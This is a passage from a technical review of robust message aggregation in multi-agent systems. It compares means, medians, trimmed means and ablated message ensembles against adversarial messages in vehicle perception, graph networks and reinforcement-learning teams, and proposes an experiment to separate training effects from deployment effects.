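With four agents, the attack lowered precision by 38 points with the mean, 28 with the soft median and 19 with the hard median. If a point of precision counts equally with and without an attacker, the mean has the best average score when fewer than about 3% of situations involve an attack. The soft median is best between about 3% and 29%, and the hard median is best above that. Both thresholds would be lower if points lost under attack matter more than points lost at random, which they probably do because an attacker can choose when to make a car miss something.

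The attacks in this experiment used only messages that were hard to tell from honest ones, whereas the robustness guarantees in earlier sections hold whatever an attacker sends. A mean would presumably do even worse against unbounded values. Tu and colleagues also found that the attack weakened as the number of honest agents grew, as one would expect, since each message then has a smaller share of the average. Attacks prepared on a different network were harder to carry out through messages than through sensor inputs, because the attacker had to match the distribution of the learned messages.

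The median's score under attack may also overstate its robustness. The attacker searched for a harmful message by following gradients, and it receives as little gradient through a hard median as an honest encoder does. If the search failed for that reason, the team would look more robust than it is.

In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in three newer perception systems. The gradient was zero on more than 99% of the attacker's message because the systems combine features and detect objects location by location. On HEAL, 500 steps of gradient search reduced average precision from 0.866 to 0.277, while a network trained in advance to write the whole harmful message reduced it to 0.200. On STAMP, the same two attacks reduced it from 0.899 to 0.136 and 0.063, respectively. None of these systems uses a median, so the size of the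 effect may not carry over. But part of the hard median's six-point lead over the soft median could be due to zero gradients hampering the attacker, and a test with a trained attack would measure that lead better.

Tu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked messages, and it kept clean performance. This makes the median's loss of clean performance harder to justify if the median is the only defence. But adversarial training prepares a network for attacks like those it trained on, while a median limits what a minority can do even if nobody anticipated the attack. A team can use both methods.

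### Graph networks that lose almost nothing

The results for graph networks are much more encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained two-layer networks to classify the nodes of four citation graphs, replacing the usual weighted mean of neighbours with a median or a trimmed mean. They trained on the labels of a tenth of the nodes, tuned on another tenth and tested on the rest. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent over five runs.

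| Dataset | Weighted mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.60 ± 0.33 | 87.20 ± 0.10 | 87.00 ± 0.47 |
| Cora-ML | 86.00 ± 0.26 | 85.67 ± 0.12 | 86.10 ± 0.35 |
| Citeseer | 71.22 ± 0.47 | 71.73 ± 0.62 | 72.40 ± 0.52 |
| Pubmed | 85.68 ± 0.23 | 85.20 ± 0.50 | 85.98 ± 0.30 |

The median beat the weighted mean on all four datasets, by half a point on average. On Pubmed, the trimmed mean scored half a point below the weighted mean, while the median scored a little above it. A network designed to preserve similarity between nodes beat all three on that dataset, with 87.60%.

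The median and the trimmed mean are nearly the same rule in this experiment, so the differences between their results mean little. The trimmed mean drops 45% of the values at each end, rounded down, which leaves only the one or two middle values for any node with ten or fewer inputs. The average node has between four and seven inputs, counting itself, so the rules differ only at nodes with many more connections than average. Yet their accuracies differ by 0.8 points on Pubmed, which gives a sense of how much these accuracies can vary for reasons unrelated to the choice of rule. Only the median's 1.2-point gain on Citeseer is clearly larger than that.

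Two other details complicate the comparison. The ordinary network weights each neighbour by the number of links it has, while the median treats all neighbours alike, so the experiment changed both the weighting and the aggregation rule. Also, in Chen and colleagues' equations, each layer aggregates before it applies its learned weights. The first of the two medians therefore acts on the documents' raw features, with no encoder before it, and only the second acts on vectors that the network has learned to produce.

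The gains under attack were large in relative terms. To measure them, Chen and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 test nodes by changing one to five links. They multiplied the accuracy at each number of changes by that number and added up the results, so a perfect score is 15. Direct attacks change the target's own links, and indirect ones change links elsewhere.

| Dataset | Direct: weighted mean | Direct: trimmed mean | Direct: median | Indirect: weighted mean | Indirect: trimmed mean | Indirect: median |
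|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 4.50 | 4.59 | 9.50 | 11.53 | 11.52 |
| Cora-ML | 2.95 | 5.51 | 5.68 | 10.08 | 11.55 | 11.62 |
| Citeseer | 1.98 | 3.56 | 3.67 | 7.81 | 9.03 | 9.43 |
| Pubmed | 1.14 | 3.80 | 3.71 | 9.12 | 11.79 | 11.89 |

The median roughly doubled the score against direct attacks on three datasets and more than tripled it on Pubmed. But its score on Cora was 4.59 out of 15, an average accuracy of only 31% when larger attacks are given more weight. Most nodes have so few neighbours that five hostile links outnumber the genuine inputs.

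### Does agreement between neighbours explain the difference?

Using a median lowered performance by 2.8 points for vehicles but did not lower it for citation graphs. This may be because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, so a node's neighbours mostly carry the same label and the middle value represents them well. Vehicles at a junction see different parts of the scene, so a median may remove what only one of them has seen. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but there is some evidence to check it against.

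Agreement is common in these graphs, as the first half of the explanation requires. Chen and colleagues measured the proportion of nodes within two links of a target that share its class, and found that it was high for most nodes.

This explanation is incomplete, however. In the experiments by Geisler and colleagues described earlier, a hard median cost 3.4 points on Cora ML, which has the same subject labels and the same tendency for neighbours to share them. That result may still fit the explanation, because diffusion had given those nodes extra neighbours from further away, which are less likely to share their subject. But it also fits the simpler explanation that Chen and colleagues' neighbourhoods were too small for the rule to matter much. A node with a single neighbour has two inputs, itself included, and their median is their mean.

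In their 2026 experiments on the vehicles, Wang and colleagues tested two published defences. ROBOSAC looks for a group of collaborators whose results agree with the receiving vehicle's own observations. LUCIA gives less weight to messages whose features look like outliers. Both treat disagreement as a sign of trouble, though neither is a median or trimmed mean. The table shows the share of objects the attack made the receiver miss, first for all objects and then for those only a collaborator could see.

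| System | Defence | All objects missed | Collaborator-only objects missed | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | none | 75.6% | 89.1% | 2.6 |
| HEAL | ROBOSAC | 26.2% | 85.5% | 4.4 |
| HEAL | LUCIA | 40.4% | 69.1% | 5.5 |
| STAMP | none | 91.2% | 88.0% | 2.2 |
| STAMP | ROBOSAC | 15.4% | 97.8% | 5.5 |
| STAMP | LUCIA | 32.5% | 66.3% | 5.6 |

ROBOSAC recovered most of the objects that the receiver could check with its own sensors, but almost none of those that only its collaborators could see. LUCIA recovered more of the collaborator-only objects, but under attack both systems raised more false alarms than the 4.2 per frame they produce without one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the filter suppressing honest collaborators along with the attacker.

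These figures measure performance under attack, so they do not show how much a median reduces a team's performance when there is no attack. They do support the mechanism: rules that rely on agreement work poorly with the information that makes communication worthwhile.

Another of their results suggests why a clean score might hide such a loss. On recordings from real vehicles and roadside units, they replaced the attacker's message with zeros, as though that collaborator had sent nothing. Average precision changed by at most 0.011, or about one point on the scale that Tu and colleagues use. If losing a collaborator's entire message changes the score so little, a median could discard most of what only one vehicle has seen and still score nearly as well as a mean, because objects that other collaborators also see dominate the overall score.

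If this explanation is right, a median team's extra misses should fall mainly on objects that only one sender can see, and the gap with the mean-trained team should shrink as more vehicles see the same object. This would be easy to check. If the extra misses were spread evenly over all objects, poor training or ordinary statistical inefficiency would be a better explanation.

### A flock that learned with a median

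None of this evidence involves agents that choose actions. In *Attack-Resilient Multi-Agent Flocking Control Using Graph Neural Networks*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and Koutsoukos (2022) come closer by training a controller for 100 simulated agents that must match velocities without colliding. Each agent communicates only with others within two metres, but information from further away reaches it over several time steps. The controller learned to imitate a central controller that observes all the agents, using 240 example runs of 200 steps each.

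Without an attacker, the median-based controller performed similarly to the same design with averaging and to the central controller on velocity matching and spacing. Bhowmick and colleagues show this only in plots, so the exact performance gap is unknown. When five of the 100 agents broadcast random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, the flock using averages dispersed, while the flock using medians held together.

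The task favours the median, which makes this result less encouraging than it looks. The agents are all trying to reach the same velocity. Part of each message is the sum of the differences between the sender's velocity and its neighbours', which approaches zero for every agent as the flock forms. Once the senders all report the same value, the median and mean are equal. Each agent also feeds its own measurements directly into its controller, so it never depends on the median for the positions of the agents nearest to it.

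More importantly, the flock had no encoders to train. The designers fixed the formula for the messages, and all the learned weights come after the aggregation, so training never had to send a gradient through the median. The result shows that a receiver can learn to act well on medians of sensible messages, but it does not show whether senders can learn what to send.

No published work seems to compare median and mean teams that learn both their messages and their actions from reward. The closest experiments compare the mean with attention. They show how good a baseline the mean is, but they do not test robust rules.

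### The mean is a different baseline in every task

It makes sense that averaging beat attention in Vanneste and colleagues' label-counting game, because every message matters equally to an agent that has to count them, and attention has three extra networks to train before it can do as well. Their agents without communication performed only slightly better than random guessing, so almost the whole score depends on the messages. If a median lost information in this game, the score would clearly drop.

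It would also start with an unnecessary handicap, because each encoder in that game ends in a ReLU, and a median often gets stuck at zero behind ReLUs, as the section on exact gradients explained. Changing only the rule would therefore exaggerate how much clean performance the median loses.

StarCraft combat gives the opposite ranking. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, averaging needed several hops to match attention in the two scenarios with ten agents, and never matched it in the hardest scenario, which has six. Matching the mean in that scenario would therefore be a weaker result for a median team than matching it in the counting game, where the mean is a stronger competitor.

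The mean's weakness in that scenario may even allow a robust rule to outperform it. Attention can do better than the mean because it need not treat all teammates alike, and a median does not treat them alike either. But attention learns which messages are useful, whereas a median selects the middle values, and there is no particular reason for those to come from the most useful teammate. A median could therefore easily do worse than both the mean and attention.

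The same experiments also produced a more promising result for robust rules. Training included a penalty on differences between neighbouring agents' vectors after communication. In the hardest scenario, this penalty sped up learning and raised the final win rate, most of all when messages could travel six hops. A median works best when senders agree, and this result shows that pushing agents towards agreement can help a team with no attacker. However, these agents used attention rather than a median, and the penalty applied to their vectors after communication. Applying it to the messages themselves might remove differences that the agents need to communicate.

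Win rates in these games are also much noisier than accuracies on citation graphs. In the six-agent scenario, when agents could communicate only over short distances, the attention team won 77.1%, 83.7% and 83.8% of its battles with one, three and six hops, with standard deviations between 7.6 and 10.0 points. If separate training runs vary this much, it would take about 120 runs of each team to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the 2.8 points Tu and colleagues measured. With five runs per method, which is common in this field, a median team could look several points better or worse than a mean team by chance.

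## Training through the rule or adding it afterwards

A designer can build a robust team without training it through a median. The plan that takes the least effort is to train with the mean, which gives every sender a gradient, and switch to a robust rule such as the median just before deployment. Training through a median or a smooth substitute avoids that late change but brings the gradient problems described earlier. A third plan is to train the receiver on small random groups of messages, then combine the actions it would take for each group instead of combining the messages. No published experiment seems to compare all three on the same team.

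### What goes wrong when the rule changes late

Suppose five senders each send a car two numbers describing the road. For the first number, they send 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 in light traffic and double those values in heavy traffic. The second number is 5 if the sender sees an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and only one sender is in a position to see one. The car was trained on the mean of each number, and it has learned to slow down when the first mean is above 4.5 and to brake when the second is above 0.5.

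| Situation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, no obstacle | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Heavy traffic, no obstacle | (6, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Light traffic, obstacle | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Heavy traffic, obstacle | (6, 1) | (4, 0) |

After a switch to the median, the car neither slows down nor brakes in any of these situations. The median preserves the traffic information on a different scale, so retraining the receiver to slow down above 3 would fix that half of the problem. But the second number is now always 0, so retraining the receiver cannot recover the information about the obstacle. The encoders would have to change, or more senders would have to see the obstacle. Training with the mean doesn't discourage such a code, because the mean preserves both pieces of information.

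How much a late switch costs should therefore depend on how alike the honest messages are. Two experiments from outside multi-agent learning fit this.

Dhasade and colleagues combined the predictions of 17 classifiers, four of which an attacker controlled. A shared network re-encodes each classifier's class probabilities, the server averages the results, and another network turns the average into a decision. A team with a shared encoder has the same structure. The researchers trained the system with the mean and switched to a trimmed mean only afterwards, because trimming during adversarial training would have taken more computation. The table gives the lowest accuracy under five attacks for each of three datasets, two of photographs (CIFAR) and one of news articles.

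| Training | Rule at deployment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | mean | 46.0% | 47.4% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary | trimmed mean | 47.0% | 67.0% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial | mean | 48.6% | 65.1% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial | trimmed mean | 51.4% | 68.0% | 77.5% |

With ordinary training, adding the rule afterwards gained almost 20 points on CIFAR-100 and practically nothing on the other two datasets. It did no visible harm, which makes sense because all 17 classifiers received the same photograph or article. The experiment didn't include a version trained through the trimmed mean, so it can't show whether that would have done better.

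The same paper gives a reason to prefer a trimmed mean to a median when the rule is added after training. Dhasade and colleagues also applied the rules directly to the class probabilities, without a trained network. Under the attack that the mean withstood best on CIFAR-100, the mean scored 78.8%, the trimmed mean 74.8% and the median 65.8%. Under the most damaging attack, they scored 39.2%, 44.9% and 41.7%. Each classifier had trained on a different mixture of classes, so for some photographs probably only a minority classified them correctly. The trimmed mean drops four values at each end but still averages the other nine, which gives a minority more influence than the median does.

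The other experiment went badly. In *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2024) changed the rule inside single trained networks. An ordinary neuron sums its weighted inputs. They replaced this sum with an approximate median of the weighted inputs, multiplied by the number of inputs, and then tried to repair the damage by tuning.

| Clean accuracy | Ordinary sum | Swapped, no tuning | Tuning only the mix of sum and median | Tuning everything |
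|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 90.8% | 18.8% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 67.9% | 10.0% | 69.1% | 71.8% |

The 10.0% is chance level, even though the swap was partial and kept 40% of the weight on the ordinary sum. A neuron's inputs are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their median to represent them all. These inputs are not agents' messages, and errors accumulate from layer to layer in a way they would not in a team that communicates once. Still, one would expect roughly this result from a team whose members each send something different.

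Tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy, but partly by bringing back the ordinary sum. When Hou and colleagues tuned only the mix of sum and median on clean digits, accuracy was 91.3%, and the three layers kept 96%, 71% and 72% of the weight on the sum. A team that kept such a mix would lose the median's guarantee.

### Combining actions instead of messages

The best-tested alternative trains agents without the median. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) call it the Ablated Message Ensemble in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages, and an attacker may replace up to $C$ of them, where $C$ is less than half of $N-1$. At every training step, the agent picks $k$ of its messages at random and acts on those and its own observations. Training involves no attackers and works with any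 reinforcement learning algorithm.

At deployment, the agent runs the same policy on every possible group of $k$ messages. If its actions are discrete, it takes the one proposed most often. If they are continuous, it takes the coordinate-wise median of the proposed actions.

This avoids starvation because the receiver picks messages regardless of their content. If the encoders are learned by backpropagation, a sender gets a gradient whenever its message is picked. With eight messages and $k=2$, every sender gets a gradient a quarter of the time, however unusual its values are.

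For continuous actions, the guarantee requires most groups to be free of bad messages:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

With nine agents, two attackers and $k=2$, 15 of the 28 pairs are clean, just over the required half. With $k=3$, only 20 of the 56 groups are clean, which is too few. When more than half of the groups are clean, the usual median guarantee applies to the chosen action, so each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest values the policy would propose from clean groups.

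For discrete actions, the winner must get more votes than there are groups containing a bad message:

$$\text{votes} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

In the same example, the condition is that the winner gets at least 14 of the 28 votes. At least one clean pair must then have voted for it. The agent can check this condition at every step by counting votes.

What these conditions promise about reward is weaker than it may sound. In the discrete case, the return under attack is at least as good as the worst return the policy could get from random clean groups of $k$ messages, and the worst may be poor. In the continuous case, the guaranteed value is the policy's clean value minus

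$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ measure how much the reward and the next state can vary between permitted actions. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_P=0.01$, the subtracted amount is already 99% of $V_{\max}$. So the guarantee for continuous actions is weak for long tasks unless the clean groups nearly agree.

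The vote can also overrule a lone witness, though it needs fewer witnesses than the median does. Suppose the policy raises an alarm whenever either message in its pair reports a target. With eight messages, one witness appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, two in 13, and three in 18, so the alarm needs at least three witnesses to win the vote. If an attacker silences two senders, five witnesses are enough, which matches the minimum of $2f+1$ for any method. A median of the eight messages would need at least six.

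Sun and colleagues tested the method in three settings, with five random seeds and $k=2$:

- In FoodCollector, nine agents with short-range sensors each look for food of their own colour and tell each other what they find. Agents lose 0.5 points for every step until they have eaten, and another point for touching poison.
- In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they have seen. They lose points when their stock does not match demand.
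- In an image task, nine agents each see small patches of a handwritten digit, move around it for five steps, and exchange learned messages of 32 numbers.

The messages in the first two tasks are fixed by design. The image task is more relevant here because its messages are learned and each receiver averages them.

The paper shows rewards as bar charts, so the results here are rankings rather than exact figures. With one or two attackers, the ensemble's reward was close to its reward with none. The undefended team's reward fell sharply, sometimes below that of an agent that ignored all messages. Adversarial training against two learned attackers was no better than no defence. The ensemble still did best with three attackers, which is more than the guarantee covers. In the image task, it also performed well against trained attackers, while the undefended and adversarially trained teams did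 not.

Larger values of $k$ raised the clean reward and lowered the reward under attack, as expected. More surprisingly, when deployment in FoodCollector used only one group, so that an agent acted on a single random pair with no vote, the agent still did much better under attack than the undefended team. With two attackers, a random pair is clean 54% of the time, so part of the benefit comes from listening to fewer senders at once.

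The method needs one pass through the policy for each group, which is 36 passes for ten agents and $k=2$. This soon becomes impractical for bigger teams. With 30 agents and three attackers, the largest permitted $k$ is 5, which gives 118,755 groups. Sampling some of the groups takes much less computation, but then the guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Two comparisons that disagree

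Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) rate the ensemble much less favourably in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. They compared it with adversarial training, an attention-based team with no defence, and their own method, Active Defense. They used five agents, five seeds and 500 test episodes per setting. The attacker altered each message with a fixed probability, and the score was the number of steps needed to finish.

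They found that the ensemble gave some protection, but it performed badly enough without attackers to lower the overall result. They attribute this to the witness problem, and one of their tasks, Treasure Hunt, is close to a worst case for it. Each agent in that task knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, so every useful message contains information that no other agent can confirm.

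The set-up disadvantaged the ensemble in other ways too. With five agents, the guarantee allows only one attacker and $k=1$, so a policy that meets its conditions receives only one message at a time. If the attacker alters each message with probability 0.3, it alters two or more of the four messages about 35% of the time, and then the guarantee fails.

Active Defense did best overall. Each message adds a set of preferences over actions, and the receiver multiplies them by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how reliable the message is, given its own observations. This is also a kind of late switch, because Yu and colleagues first trained the policy with every weight set to 1, and only then trained the estimator on a mixture of honest and false messages. If honest messages get weights near 1, the policy's inputs are almost the same as in training, which a median does not guarantee. But they acknowledge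 that reliability is hard to judge when messages contain unique information, so the method also has the witness problem.

In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite about clean performance. They added the ensemble to two systems that learn whom to communicate with, in teams of seven to ten agents. They also tested their own method, DMAC, in which an adversary learns to cut the most important links while the team retrains without them. The table shows success rates for one of the two systems, T2MAC, without an attack and under a learned attack.

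| Method | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator and prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC alone | 81.2%, 27.8% | 87.4%, 30.1% | 91.7%, 45.8% | 88.6%, 37.9% |
| With the ensemble | 82.2%, 37.6% | 88.3%, 42.4% | 91.9%, 50.8% | 89.2%, 40.5% |
| With DMAC | 83.7%, 60.4% | 89.5%, 62.7% | 93.8%, 70.4% | 90.7%, 66.3% |

Over both systems and all four tasks, the ensemble raised the clean success rate by about one point on average. This result has no error bars, so it is better read as no loss than as a gain. Team size may explain part of the disagreement. Against one attacker, the guarantee allows each policy to use one message out of four in a team of five, but four out of nine in a team of ten. The amount of private information in the tasks probably matters too. Neither paper varied either factor, so both explanations are guesses.

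The results under attack also differ. Sun and colleagues found almost no loss with one or two attackers, while here the ensemble's success rate in StarCraft fell from 82% to 38%. An attack on more messages than the guarantee covers could cause a drop like this.

DMAC's teams trained only against cut links, yet they became far more robust to false messages. This complicates the earlier warning that surviving lost messages is not enough. Cutting the most important links, instead of random ones, seems to be a good way to stop a team from depending on any single sender.

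Results on adversarial training are just as mixed. Yu and colleagues found it fairly reliable, though it slightly reduced clean performance, while Tu and colleagues found no loss of clean performance for vehicles. Sun and colleagues, whose attackers could replace messages completely, found that it didn't help. *Among Us* (2023), which introduced the ROBOSAC filter discussed earlier, gives poor generalisation as a reason to avoid adversarial training.

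### An experiment that would isolate the effect of training

To find out what training through a median adds, an experimenter could train teams with the mean, a smooth median and a hard median, and deploy each kind with the mean and with the hard median. That makes six combinations. Write $R_{a,b}$ for the clean reward of a team trained with rule $a$ and deployed with rule $b$. Then

$$R_{\text{mean},\text{mean}} - R_{\text{med},\text{med}} = \left(R_{\text{mean},\text{mean}} - R_{\text{mean},\text{med}}\right) - \left(R_{\text{med},\text{med}} - R_{\text{mean},\text{med}}\right)$$

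The left side is the total loss in clean performance from using a median. The first bracket on the right is the loss from switching to the median after training, and the second is how much of that loss training through the median recovers.

Each combination needs its own tuning. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments and found that settings such as the learning rate mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks. A learning rate chosen for the mean could easily make the median look worse than it is. Every combination should get the same number of tuning trials. Each trial should be scored with the rule that will be used in deployment, on seeds that the final comparison does not use.

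Li and colleagues also found that sharing parameters between agents, which helps gradients get through a median, can make teams less robust. The experiment should therefore include both shared and separate encoders if computing time allows. The networks can be identical in all six combinations, because a median adds no parameters. Each combination should also train for the same number of environment steps, including any warm-up on the mean.

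Each combination needs at least ten seeds. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the StarCraft results described earlier, a comparison with ten seeds per combination can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Confidence intervals on the differences would show whether more seeds are needed.

The task should let the experimenter set how many senders see each fact. With five senders, that number could be one, two, three or five, and teams of nine and fifteen senders could use similar proportions. Three team sizes, four degrees of overlap, six combinations and ten seeds require 720 training runs, excluding tuning and with only one type of encoder. A team without communication and an Ablated Message Ensemble would be useful for comparison. The attacker should be trained separately against each combination, and not only with gradient-based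 methods, because a hard median blocks gradients.

The table shows how to interpret some invented clean scores. Each column gives the training rule and then the deployment rule.

| Mean, mean | Mean, median | Smooth, median | Hard, median | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 | 89 | 89 | the messages were redundant anyway, so a late switch is enough |
| 90 | 60 | 88 | 88 | training through the rule repairs the mismatch |
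| 90 | 60 | 88 | 65 | the hard rule's gradient is the obstacle |
| 90 | 60 | 62 | 61 | the information cannot get through, or training failed |
| 90 | 88 | 80 | 75 | training through the rule does harm, so switch late |

Giving every sender all the facts resolves the ambiguity in the fourth row. If the loss then disappears, the median was discarding private information; otherwise, the training caused the loss.

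The remaining combinations, trained with a median but deployed with the mean, show what kind of code the team learned. If the senders learned to send shared estimates, performance should barely change. It should drop if they learned the code with two senders at each extreme, because the mean of $-M$, $-M$, $x$, $M$ and $M$ is $x/5$, and the receiver would react too weakly. A high clean score when only one of five senders sees each fact would also suggest this code, especially if the reward under attack is poor.

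### Choosing a method

Until someone runs such an experiment, the choice depends mostly on what the senders can see and whether the team is already trained. Some of these recommendations have much better support than others.

| Situation | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only one sender knows something essential | let more senders see it, or give the receiver a way to check it | strong: a proof covers every rule |
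| The team is trained on the mean, and its senders see much the same things | try a trimmed mean with $k=f$, and retrain the receiver if clean performance drops | moderate: it worked for Dhasade and colleagues' classifiers, but is untested on agents |
| The team is trained on the mean, and its senders see different things | retrain the encoders too, and check that enough senders see each fact | weak to moderate: Hou and colleagues' networks collapsed without tuning, but they are only an analogy |
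| A new team with a shared encoder and overlapping views | train through a trimmed mean, starting with a smooth version | moderate: graph networks and vehicles did well, but nobody has tested it with learning from reward |
| A new team with separate encoders | use a smooth rule with positive gradients, and watch each sender's share | weak: it follows from the derivatives alone |
| Seven or more agents, with several witnesses to most facts | use the Ablated Message Ensemble | fairly strong under attack, from tests on agents; the papers disagree about its clean cost |
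| Any team that can afford more training | retrain it with its most important links cut | promising: large gains in eight comparisons, all from Ma and colleagues |
| Attacks of a known kind | add adversarial training to whichever rule the team uses | mixed: it helped in two studies and failed in one |
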